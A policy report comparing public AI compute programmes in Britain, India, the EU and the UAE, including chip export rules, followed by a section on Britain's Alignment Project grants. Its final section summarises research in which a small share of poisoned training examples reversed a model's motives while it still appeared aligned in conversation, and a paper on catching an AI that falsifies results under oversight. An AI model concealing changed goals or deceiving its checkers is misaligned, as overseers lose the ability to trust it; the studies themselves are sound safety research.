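| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Up to 20,000 over three months |
| Innovator | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 over six months |
| AI for science call | Researchers in priority scientific fields | 200,000 to 1 million |
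| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the state considers strategic | Up to 1 million |

*Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, published by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, sets out the terms of the Innovator round that closed in January 2026. The round offered 2 million hours of computing time, enough for between 13 and 40 projects. Applicants had to review about five rival proposals each or lose their own place. UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers and used a partial lottery to choose among the strong ones. Winners received computing time but no money. UKRI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology can pause any project if an urgent national need arises.

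Start-ups get public computing time through Sovereign AI, a £500 million state fund that works like a venture capital firm. DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes the package as investment, computing time and fast visas. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists the fund's criteria, including relevance to British capability and a real need for compute. Recipients go through due diligence and must comply with British law, including copyright law. Some of the first six start-ups to win computing time also gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments. This is the programme's strongest condition because it gives the state a claim on future investment in the company as well as a say in how it uses the machine.

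### What users asked for and produced

The fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours in its first three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard can supply about 48 million hours a year if every chip runs day and night, so start-ups alone had asked for about seventeen months of the machine's full capacity. Applicants tend to ask for a lot when something is free, so this overstates what they would have bought, but there is still a shortage. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the start-ups' share, without publishing the size of that share before or after. The first six companies could have received up to 6 million hours in total, at the limit of 1 million each.

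Salmon summarises the best evidence on results, an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 British universities ran 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to innovations or new products or services. The evaluators called the speed of construction "remarkable" by the standards of government projects. They found that capacity had met demand in the period they studied, though it was beginning to run short as Sovereign AI handed out more time.

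These results are encouraging, but they come from asking people who received something free whether it was useful. A comparison with rejected applicants would be stronger evidence, and the Innovator lottery could make one possible, since chance alone decided between some applicants. Some valuable work needs nothing close to a frontier model. For example, Dawn's users have built tools that may speed up the design of personalised cancer vaccines by picking out the parts of a tumour that the immune system should attack.

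The government's forecast of demand is much less convincing. Technopolis, another consultancy, estimates that British demand for AI compute is already 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and will reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. Supplying even 33 billion hours would take 3.8 million H100s running nonstop, nearly a fifth of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's count, which cannot be right for Britain alone. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15 percent of British demand, yet Isambard and Dawn together could supply less than 0.2 percent of 33 billion hours. The 15 percent probably describes only the people who answered its survey, and Technopolis acknowledges that they were disproportionately users of national machines.

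Isambard also fell in the world supercomputer rankings, from eleventh in November 2025 to fifteenth a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. These positions overstate the machines' standing, because the rankings cover only supercomputers whose owners submit results, and most AI companies do not.

### How long a frontier run would take

A simple formula shows how far Isambard is from the frontier:

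Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Isambard would need a little over eight years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold in the American rule of January 2025. It has about 5,400 chips, each with a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so this estimate is based on 35 percent of that speed, or 1.89 × 10^18 FLOP per second in total. At the same efficiency, 200,000 of these chips would complete the run in 83 days.

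The inputs are fairly reliable. Nvidia rates the H100 at 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Meta's published figures for its Llama 3.1 model of 2024 support the 35 percent. Training took 30.8 million H100 hours to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 35 percent of the rated speed. The size of the run is the least certain input, because leading developers no longer publish it. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, and the largest runs since then are probably bigger.

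Isambard's chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for much of its training. Using 8-bit numbers would cut Isambard's time to about four years, but that estimate also assumes that no chip fails and that nobody else uses the machine during that time.

The training run in this example needs about 400 million GPU hours, which would cost about $800 million at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek has used in its own accounts. This fits the estimate in *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and may soon cost several billion. The $800 million excludes salaries, data and all the experiments before the final run, and it would change with rental prices, which are volatile. *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, a TechRadar opinion article by an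 employee of the computing marketplace io.net, reports that rents for Nvidia's newest chips rose by nearly half in two months of 2026.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continued, a frontier run in 2030 would cost between 16 and 150 times as much as one in 2026. Hardly anyone could pay the higher figure, so growth will probably slow. Still, an AIRR twenty times larger would have the equivalent of roughly 110,000 of today's chips. If they were all in one place, Britain could use them in 2030 to complete a run the size of xAI's 2025 run in about five months.

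DeepSeek's V3 shows that a public machine can train a good model, even though it cannot train the best one. V3 came close to the best American models of late 2024. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, which Isambard could supply in three weeks. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research, and few teams in the world could match its engineers.

### What 5,448 chips can do

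Sovereign AI's largest award, 1 million hours, provides about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That is enough for a start-up to build a specialised model for biology or robotics. Fine-tuning, continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of examples, often takes only hundreds or thousands of hours. Many safety experiments also work at this scale, such as training a small model to behave deceptively and then testing whether other methods detect it.

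Isambard could also keep a strong open-weight model running in an emergency, which is its clearest strategic benefit. If Kimi K3 needs as much memory for its users' conversations as for its weights, each copy would take about 70 H100s. The machine could then run more than 70 copies at once, each serving many people. UKRI can pause other projects, so the government could make room for the model quickly.

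Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute, which has priority access to public compute, can run any open-weight model themselves and examine its internal workings. More chips would let them run more of these tests, but they would still need the developer's permission to examine a closed model such as Claude in the same way.

### India: subsidised hours and national languages

India has committed about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion) to its IndiaAI Mission (Singh and Sengupta, 2025, *Sovereign AI*). Britain builds machines and gives users free time on them, while India mostly pays private cloud companies to supply the chips and subsidises the price for researchers and start-ups. By late 2025 the government counted about 38,000 GPUs in the scheme, and users paid an average of 65 rupees an hour, less than one dollar. This approach gets chips into use faster than constructing a new building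 would, but the companies own the machines, so the state has influence over them only as long as its contracts last.

The mission also concentrates its help more than Britain does. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU hours. That is eighteen times the British ceiling and enough for roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of the frontier run above. In February 2026 Sarvam announced models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. They are meant to work well in Indian languages, which American developers have less reason to prioritise. Bhashini, a government translation service, has the same aim. Chatham House says India also wants to use AI more widely for social welfare, including in health care and farming.

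Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, model a government that divides a budget among data, compute, models and norms. They express a country's control over its models, M, on a scale from 0 to 1:

M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ × D × C, with a maximum of 1

x is direct spending on models, and a is how effectively the country uses the money. Each extra rupee buys a little less control than the last. D and C are the country's capacity in data and compute, also from 0 to 1, and θ is how much the two reinforce each other. Because the formula multiplies D by C, an unbalanced programme wastes money. Data at 0.2 and compute at 0.8 give a product of 0.16, while the same total capacity split evenly, with both at 0.5, gives 0.25.

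The formula is an assumption about how the parts combine, and nobody has measured θ. It explains their main criticism, that India risks acquiring "sovereign inputs" without "sovereign outcomes". India has chips and model projects but no coordinated system for updating models after release, correcting their biases and checking how their behaviour changes. A model that depends on foreign services for each update can gradually stop being national. The same criticism applies to Britain, whose largest awards go to start-ups that will have to pay for their own computing once their awarded hours run out.

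### The European Union: one large machine and several planned ones

The EU has the largest public AI machine of the three. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs. The EU and the German authorities split its cost of about €500 million. On the assumptions used for Isambard, it would take about 23 months to complete the 2025-sized frontier training run. France expected delivery of its own large machine, Alice Recoque, to begin in 2026.

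The European Commission's more ambitious plan is for AI gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. The essay on the OECD's site puts the EU's commitment to AI computing at over €20 billion and expects five gigafactories by 2027. That date looks unrealistic because construction had not begun by June 2026. Much of the money has to come from private investors, who will want customers before they build.

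The European Commission wants the planned Cloud and AI Development Act to speed up permits for data centres and encourage public bodies to buy secure European cloud services. It aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Unlike the AI Act, the planned law is mainly about supply and would put few duties on model developers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve it, which usually takes more than a year, and faster permits alone would not make electricity or chips available.

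European governments have also chosen to share control of their machines. RAND's *AI ecosystems in the Netherlands and the UK* (2026) contrasts British policy, which emphasises domestic control and speed, with Dutch policy, which relies on common European infrastructure. Sharing gives a small country access to a machine it could not afford alone, but the Dutch government cannot clear JUPITER for an emergency the way British officials could clear Isambard.

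### Could pooled capacity reach the frontier?

Supporters of pooling can point out that the eight-year figure applies to one machine in one country. A single gigafactory with 100,000 H100-class chips would finish the same run in about 24 weeks, or sooner with newer chips. Five gigafactories working together would need about five weeks. The run would cost $800 million, a small part of what the EU has already committed. On these numbers, a European coalition could train a 2025 frontier-class model, and money would not be the main obstacle.

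The main constraint would be time. If the cost of frontier runs doubles or more each year, a gigafactory that opens two years late will have to match runs that cost four to twelve times as much as those it was planned for. The coalition's governments would also have to give one project most of their best machines for months, while their own universities and start-ups waited. Airbus, which the essay cites as a precedent, had decades to catch up with Boeing, and aircraft did not become obsolete in a year.

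Chips spread across several sites are also harder to use than the same number in one building. During training, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results, adjust the weights and start again, often every few seconds. Slow connections between sites leave them idle. Researchers are working on methods that let each site train for longer between exchanges. The essay describes a project by GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol on one such method, federated learning, in which sites share model updates but not their data. These methods suit governments that will not send sensitive records abroad, but nobody has publicly shown a frontier model trained this way.

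The TechRadar article proposes pooling on a smaller scale, with the government buying idle capacity for start-ups. It cites an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters in which the average GPU was in use only 5 percent of the time. The author's employer sells access to this kind of pooled capacity, but the idea is still sensible for running and fine-tuning models, where each job needs few chips. It would do little for a large training run, because idle chips spread across many server rooms cannot exchange results quickly enough.

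### The chips remain foreign

American companies designed the main AI chips in every machine described here. Nvidia supplied Isambard and JUPITER, Intel supplied Dawn, and AMD is supplying the Cambridge upgrade. DSIT presented the AMD purchase as a way to diversify, and it does reduce exposure to one company's shortages or price rises. It does not protect against action by the US government, which has authority over all three companies. JUPITER's designers planned to use a European processor, SiPearl's Rhea1, in part of the machine, but it was not ready when JUPITER opened.

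In January 2025 the United States announced a framework, later rescinded, that exempted 18 allies from most of its limits on chip purchases. Britain, France and Germany were on the list, but India and Poland were not. Under the framework, a pooled European project would have begun with some members exempt from most of the limits and others subject to them.

However, an export ban on chips works more slowly than the June order did, because installed chips keep running after a government stops new sales. The owner loses out gradually as parts fail and the machine falls behind newer ones. A state with its own machine and a copy of an open-weight model would still depend on foreign chips, but it would have several years to find another supplier, whereas Anthropic's customers had one evening.

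In November 2026 Sovereign AI and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, a British designer of AI chips, in a funding round of more than £500 million. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* gives less reliance on overseas technology as one aim. But the other investors include CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced chips. Software also ties Britain to foreign suppliers. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* counts more than 200,000 British developers in the company's own programme, and people who have learned to program one company's chips are slow to change. Chatham House seems right that a fully homegrown AI industry is unrealistic for Britain.

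### Does public compute move developers?

Frontier developers do not need the compute these programmes offer. Google's chips, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, could supply Sovereign AI's largest award in 12 minutes and a year of Isambard's output in under ten hours. Compute has tended to flow from developers to governments instead. In June, Anthropic's concessions to Washington included a share of its computing power for government research.

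The June order was also a direct test of whether public compute gives a state influence. Britain had Isambard and an additional £1 billion commitment when Washington restricted Fable 5, but British users lost the model at the same time as everyone else. There is no public sign that Isambard helped them regain access. It could have made Britain more resilient by running an open-weight substitute, but influence would have meant that Anthropic or the Commerce Department treated Britain differently because of the compute it owned.

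AIRR's formal aims never included influence over frontier developers. *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, the BidStats notice for the £265,224 evaluation that the government commissioned from London Economics, listed greater scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider adoption and safer AI. The programme has arguably made progress on the first two. Ministers made the broader promise about shaping the future of AI in their roadmap.

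Public compute gives the state some influence over small companies. Start-ups that want computing time agree to work in Britain, accept checks on their conduct and sometimes let the fund invest first. Doubleword, one of the first six companies to receive computing time, later won one of the first two contracts in a £180 million procurement programme and will try to make the state's own computing cheaper. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* says that both winners will do all their development work in the UK. Some of these companies would have stayed in Britain anyway, but the published record does not show which ones.

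If one of these companies became a frontier developer, the conditions attached to its early computing time would matter much more, but they would not be enough to keep it British. A right to invest first does not stop the owners from selling the company later, as DeepMind's owners did, and the power to block a foreign takeover comes from a separate law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021.

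## The United Arab Emirates: American chips on Gulf soil

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building far more computing capacity than Britain, but it needs American permission to buy the chips and American companies to run them. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that would draw about 200 times as much power as Isambard-AI.

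### What each side brings

The UAE contributes land, electricity, capital and fast permits. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is also the national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's interests are hard to separate from the state's. Nvidia supplies the chips, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). Cisco and Japan's SoftBank are also partners.

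In return for American technology, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In May 2025, the White House described the investment promise as a matching commitment, under which the UAE would finance or build data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

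Electricity is the UAE's strongest asset. The business adviser Andrea Zanon calculates in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) that Stargate UAE at full load would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use today. The whole campus would raise national electricity consumption by a quarter. State companies are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should deliver another gigawatt around the clock from 2027.

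Zanon thinks coordination matters more than the energy itself, because the same state plans the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand. American developers can wait years for a grid connection. At the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for an American site, delaying a gigawatt of capacity by a year would cost about $5.5 billion.

Much of the money still goes to American suppliers. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) gives an average construction cost in the UAE of about $11 million per megawatt, or $11 billion for a gigawatt. If that figure excludes the chips, as such estimates usually do, most of the remaining $19 billion pays for computing equipment.

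### Who can buy the chips

At first the United States controlled the number of chips the UAE could import. Under a preliminary agreement reported in May 2025, the UAE could have imported up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. The first large approval for G42 was much smaller, allowing it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The Commerce Department granted that approval in November 2025. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these chips would use roughly 70 megawatts.

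In July 2026 the department's export bureau, BIS, switched to a list of approved buyers. It published the change in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, a law firm summary on Mondaq, lists the companies.

| Buyer in the UAE | Can it buy advanced AI chips without a licence? |
|---|---|
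| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes, but state-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably |
| Any other company | No, unless BIS approves it by name |

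Press reports that the UAE no longer needs licences were too simple, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out. Approved buyers still face controls on how they use the chips and whom they serve.

The deadline for G42 and Core42 is the most demanding condition. By 6 April 2027 they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS to keep their status. BIS would judge an application case by case, considering national security, foreign policy and the company's compliance record.

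Becoming American presumably means moving the companies' legal home to the United States. G42, the country's national champion, could keep its Emirati shareholders but would become a foreign company in the UAE. Washington, which already has control over the chips, would also gain authority over G42 under the nationality principle.

BIS can also change the terms quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual requirements for public notice, comment and a delay before they take effect. The UAE's new status began on 10 July, four days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and Washington could end it just as quickly.

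The security conditions are meant to keep chips and computing time away from China. In 2025 the US and UAE governments agreed to strengthen checks on customers' identities, and the UAE promised measures against the illegal resale or transfer of chips. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

### What the UAE gained besides chips

Beyond AI, the July rule gave the Emirati government and approved companies easier access to some military equipment, commercial satellites and technology for oil production, desalination and civil nuclear power. BIS also lifted several restrictions related to missiles and drones. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

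This is good evidence that the UAE influenced the American government. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years, and earlier administrations had refused because they feared the technology would leak to China. Washington accepted that risk for the UAE but did not offer Saudi Arabia the same terms.

But the data centres may not have been the main reason. BIS emphasised that the UAE had supported the war against Iran, which began in February 2026, and that it is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. It also cited Emirati investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion", though Semafor describes that sum as a pledge. The UAE would probably have had a strong case for better treatment even without the campus, but the campus gave it a use for large numbers of chips.

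### A say over the models?

None of the published terms gives the UAE a say in how OpenAI trains its models, what they refuse to do or when new versions come out. The original announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud platforms) and approved cloud providers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Connecting them all would make the UAE a very large customer of companies it does not control.

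Hosting models in Abu Dhabi would not have protected those customers from the June order against Anthropic, which covered foreigners wherever they were. It could even make a similar order easier to justify, because the developer of a closed model would have to send the weights there, and that is a more conventional export than remote use.

The UAE has a host's usual authority over the site and, in the extreme case, could cut off its electricity. But a shutdown would also hurt Emirati users, so this power is more useful for giving Washington a reason to stay on good terms than for changing a model.

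The Emirati government has more control over the chips it buys for itself. Its agencies can now import them without individual licences and run open-weight models on them. The state oil company ADNOC has ENERGYai, an AI system built around a 70-billion-parameter language model that draws on more than 50 years of company data. Even so, on 2 November 2026 ADNOC and G42 announced a partnership with OpenAI to plan oil production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). ADNOC expects OpenAI's software to cut some planning from months to hours, while its staff keep control of important decisions.

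Shareholding is another possible route to influence. MGX owns minority stakes in OpenAI and other American AI companies. These may give Abu Dhabi better access to executives but do not let it decide what the companies build.

### Iranian strikes and the new plan

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, so the strikes took capacity away for much longer than the June order did. Amazon has decided not to restore one of its three Emirati zones (groups of data centres), according to *Sovereign AI Will Run Faster on Shared Compute*, an Entrepreneur Middle East opinion article by builders of a computing network that would benefit if customers spread their work across more sites.

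Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in an April video that mapped its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American forces, while Washington rewarded the UAE for supporting the war. The alliance therefore helped the UAE get the chips and made the site a target.

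In September 2026 Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the plan. The later phases would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus on a 26-square-kilometre site. Officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

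As Zanon points out, each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. Splitting up the chips can also slow large training runs. But the 2025 announcement described the campus as a base for serving the nearly half of the world's population who live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Dispersal would do less harm to that purpose, because separate sites can process users' requests independently. The first gigawatt will probably stay in one place and would still be large enough for a major training run.

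The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that this phase was almost finished and quoted an executive at a state AI company as saying that work had "never stopped" during the war. On 26 November, The National still referred to the cluster in the future tense. The credit rating agency S&P expects the full gigawatt to take about three years, and any capacity beyond that is only planned.

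The war has not driven American companies away. In September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030. But in October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that data centres across the region could be targets if the fighting resumed.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that cannot legally buy the best American chips have been renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites Nikkei Asia for these figures.

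The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. For Nvidia's H100:

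990 × 16 = 15,840 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

This agrees with the estimate of about 750 chips in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company renting just under the limit could still do serious work, since 750 such chips would take about five months to supply the 2.8 million GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. But they would use only about 1 megawatt of Stargate UAE's first 200.

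Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. This would matter for the UAE's dispersed network. Sellers also have to check who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes the seller knows about the prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

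The rule also covers chips that are already running. An owner that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs American authorisation, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Those that do not get one may face restrictions on future chip purchases, a serious threat to any owner that will need replacements.

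The rule also applies to the UAE's approved buyers, because their status does not override controls on how they use the chips. The immediate harm to the country is probably small, since it had already agreed to cut AI ties with China. BIS also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. This may even benefit the UAE, which competes with some of these countries for data centres and whose approved buyers can still import chips without individual licences.

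### A declaration and a threatened tax

The day before BIS released the rule, the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration, which came out of Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The UAE had joined Pax Silica in January 2026. The declaration's other signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Kingdom (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026).

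The governments agreed to protect AI technology and infrastructure from theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors, and agreed that more diverse suppliers are needed. Five proposed working groups would cover subjects such as supply chains and security, and participants discussed what these could produce within six months, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The published accounts mention no penalty for a government that breaks the pledge.

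Singapore's experience suggests that membership offers little protection from American controls. It signed the declaration on 15 November, and the next day BIS put it on the list of countries with a higher risk of diversion. The UAE's better treatment comes from the July rule, which Washington issued separately.

On 20 November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, saying that otherwise China would take them all. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he had not yet told his own officials. He gave no rate, date or method of enforcement, and it is unclear whether the tax would cover existing sites.

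IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that Congress holds the power to tax and that Trump did not name any other authority. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Stargate UAE might also escape a tax on American builders because G42 is building it, but that defence would weaken if G42 became an American company. The matching investment gives the UAE a better argument, since the deal is supposed to produce as much capacity in the United States as in Abu Dhabi.

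Whatever happens to the tax, the threat is a warning to companies planning projects in the Gulf. Trump had stood beside the UAE's president at the unveiling of the campus 18 months earlier. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) had already called American chip policy inconsistent and advised allies to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control.

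### Can a host become indispensable?

Emirati officials and executives defend this dependence as a choice. Spring Fu, of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, says a mid-sized country cannot lead everywhere and should use its size to advantage in a few areas. She argues that international partnerships help a small state build national capability. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sees AI services as a possible export industry, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

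The argument is that a partner can have influence without owning the technology if others would find it hard to do without that partner. American companies need electricity, and American voters are making it harder to get. By 20 November voters had backed limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballots on the issue, according to Ballotpedia, an American election database. If American projects stall, a country that can quickly deliver a gigawatt becomes more valuable as a partner.

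In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, argues that unpredictable American policy could also help the Gulf, as companies spread their digital services across regions and look for stable places to host them. Iranian missiles make the UAE a less obvious choice, though hardened sites could eventually become a selling point.

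The UAE is useful to American companies but not indispensable in the way ASML is to chipmakers. S&P expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia together to add 2 to 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, less than 2 percent of the world total, while the United States and Canada contribute 70 percent of the new capacity. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain wants more than 6 gigawatts by 2034 and would welcome projects that the UAE lost. An American company that left Abu Dhabi would lose time and money, but the UAE could replace Nvidia's chips only by turning to China, which would break the agreement that gave it the chips.

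## Public money for research: Britain's Alignment Project and South Korea's national models

Governments can also pay for the research behind AI models. Britain funds outside researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and hopes that developers everywhere will use the results. South Korea pays its own companies to become developers. The British fund was worth about $36 million in February 2026, while the Korean government wants to invest nearly a hundred times as much in one model from 2027.

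### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support it, as do charities, venture funds and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, so British taxpayers provide less than the full £27 million. Some partners also pay for projects in their own country. For example, two researchers at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, received their money from a Canadian programme (Amii, 2026).

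More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied for Alignment Project grants. AISI judged each short application on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, then shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those teams improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, about one in thirteen of all applicants. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. Recipients can also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models and regular advice from an AISI researcher.

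UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals. One is to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and the other is to design systems that do not try to. AISI invites mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, as well as computer scientists, to work on these goals. At Stanford, for example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose end point follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language.

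Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and the announcement of LawZero's grant does not mention how the fund handled the overlap. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but a public fund should explain how it deals with it.

The biggest doubt about the project is whether it will continue. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants for the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who changed fields because of the first round may find nothing to apply for when their grants end.

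### What the grants have produced

The grants are recent, and the first papers appeared between July and September 2026. The paper most relevant to developers tests alignment midtraining, a method that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have written about. A developer further trains a model that has learned from general text, using documents that describe the values it should have, before later training teaches it to act as an assistant. The hope is that the model will apply those values in situations the later training never covered.

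Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested midtraining on open-weight models with up to 110 billion parameters in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In their invented task, the model chooses a ship for a trading voyage. They trained one group of models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both groups on 8,192 example decisions in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the profit models chose profit 92 percent of the time, so midtraining had worked.

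The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with decisions that favoured the opposite motive. The charter models now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the profit models chose profit 46 percent of the time. In ordinary conversation, the altered charter model praised the charter about as often as before, so a tester who only talked to it would have missed the change.

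Midtraining also did a poor job of teaching rules that the later training left out. The later examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another.

Developers should worry about these results if their own methods resemble this one, but Baines and colleagues say it is uncertain whether they do, because companies publish little about their practice. A company can reply that its unpublished method is better, and nobody outside can check. More grant money would not solve this, because the missing information belongs to the developers.

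*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) takes up another question that AISI's alignment team had published. Suppose an AI drafts a long contract, and whether the contract is correct depends on thousands of human judgements. Checking them all would be impractical. One proposed answer is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. Debate relies on the two AIs being equally able and at least one being honest. The paper shows that a person can sometimes check a single AI instead.

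Their main condition is that the result must be robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. An AI that wants to pass off a false result must then falsify more than that fraction. If the checker picks k judgements at random, the chance of missing every false one is at most:

(1 − ε)^k

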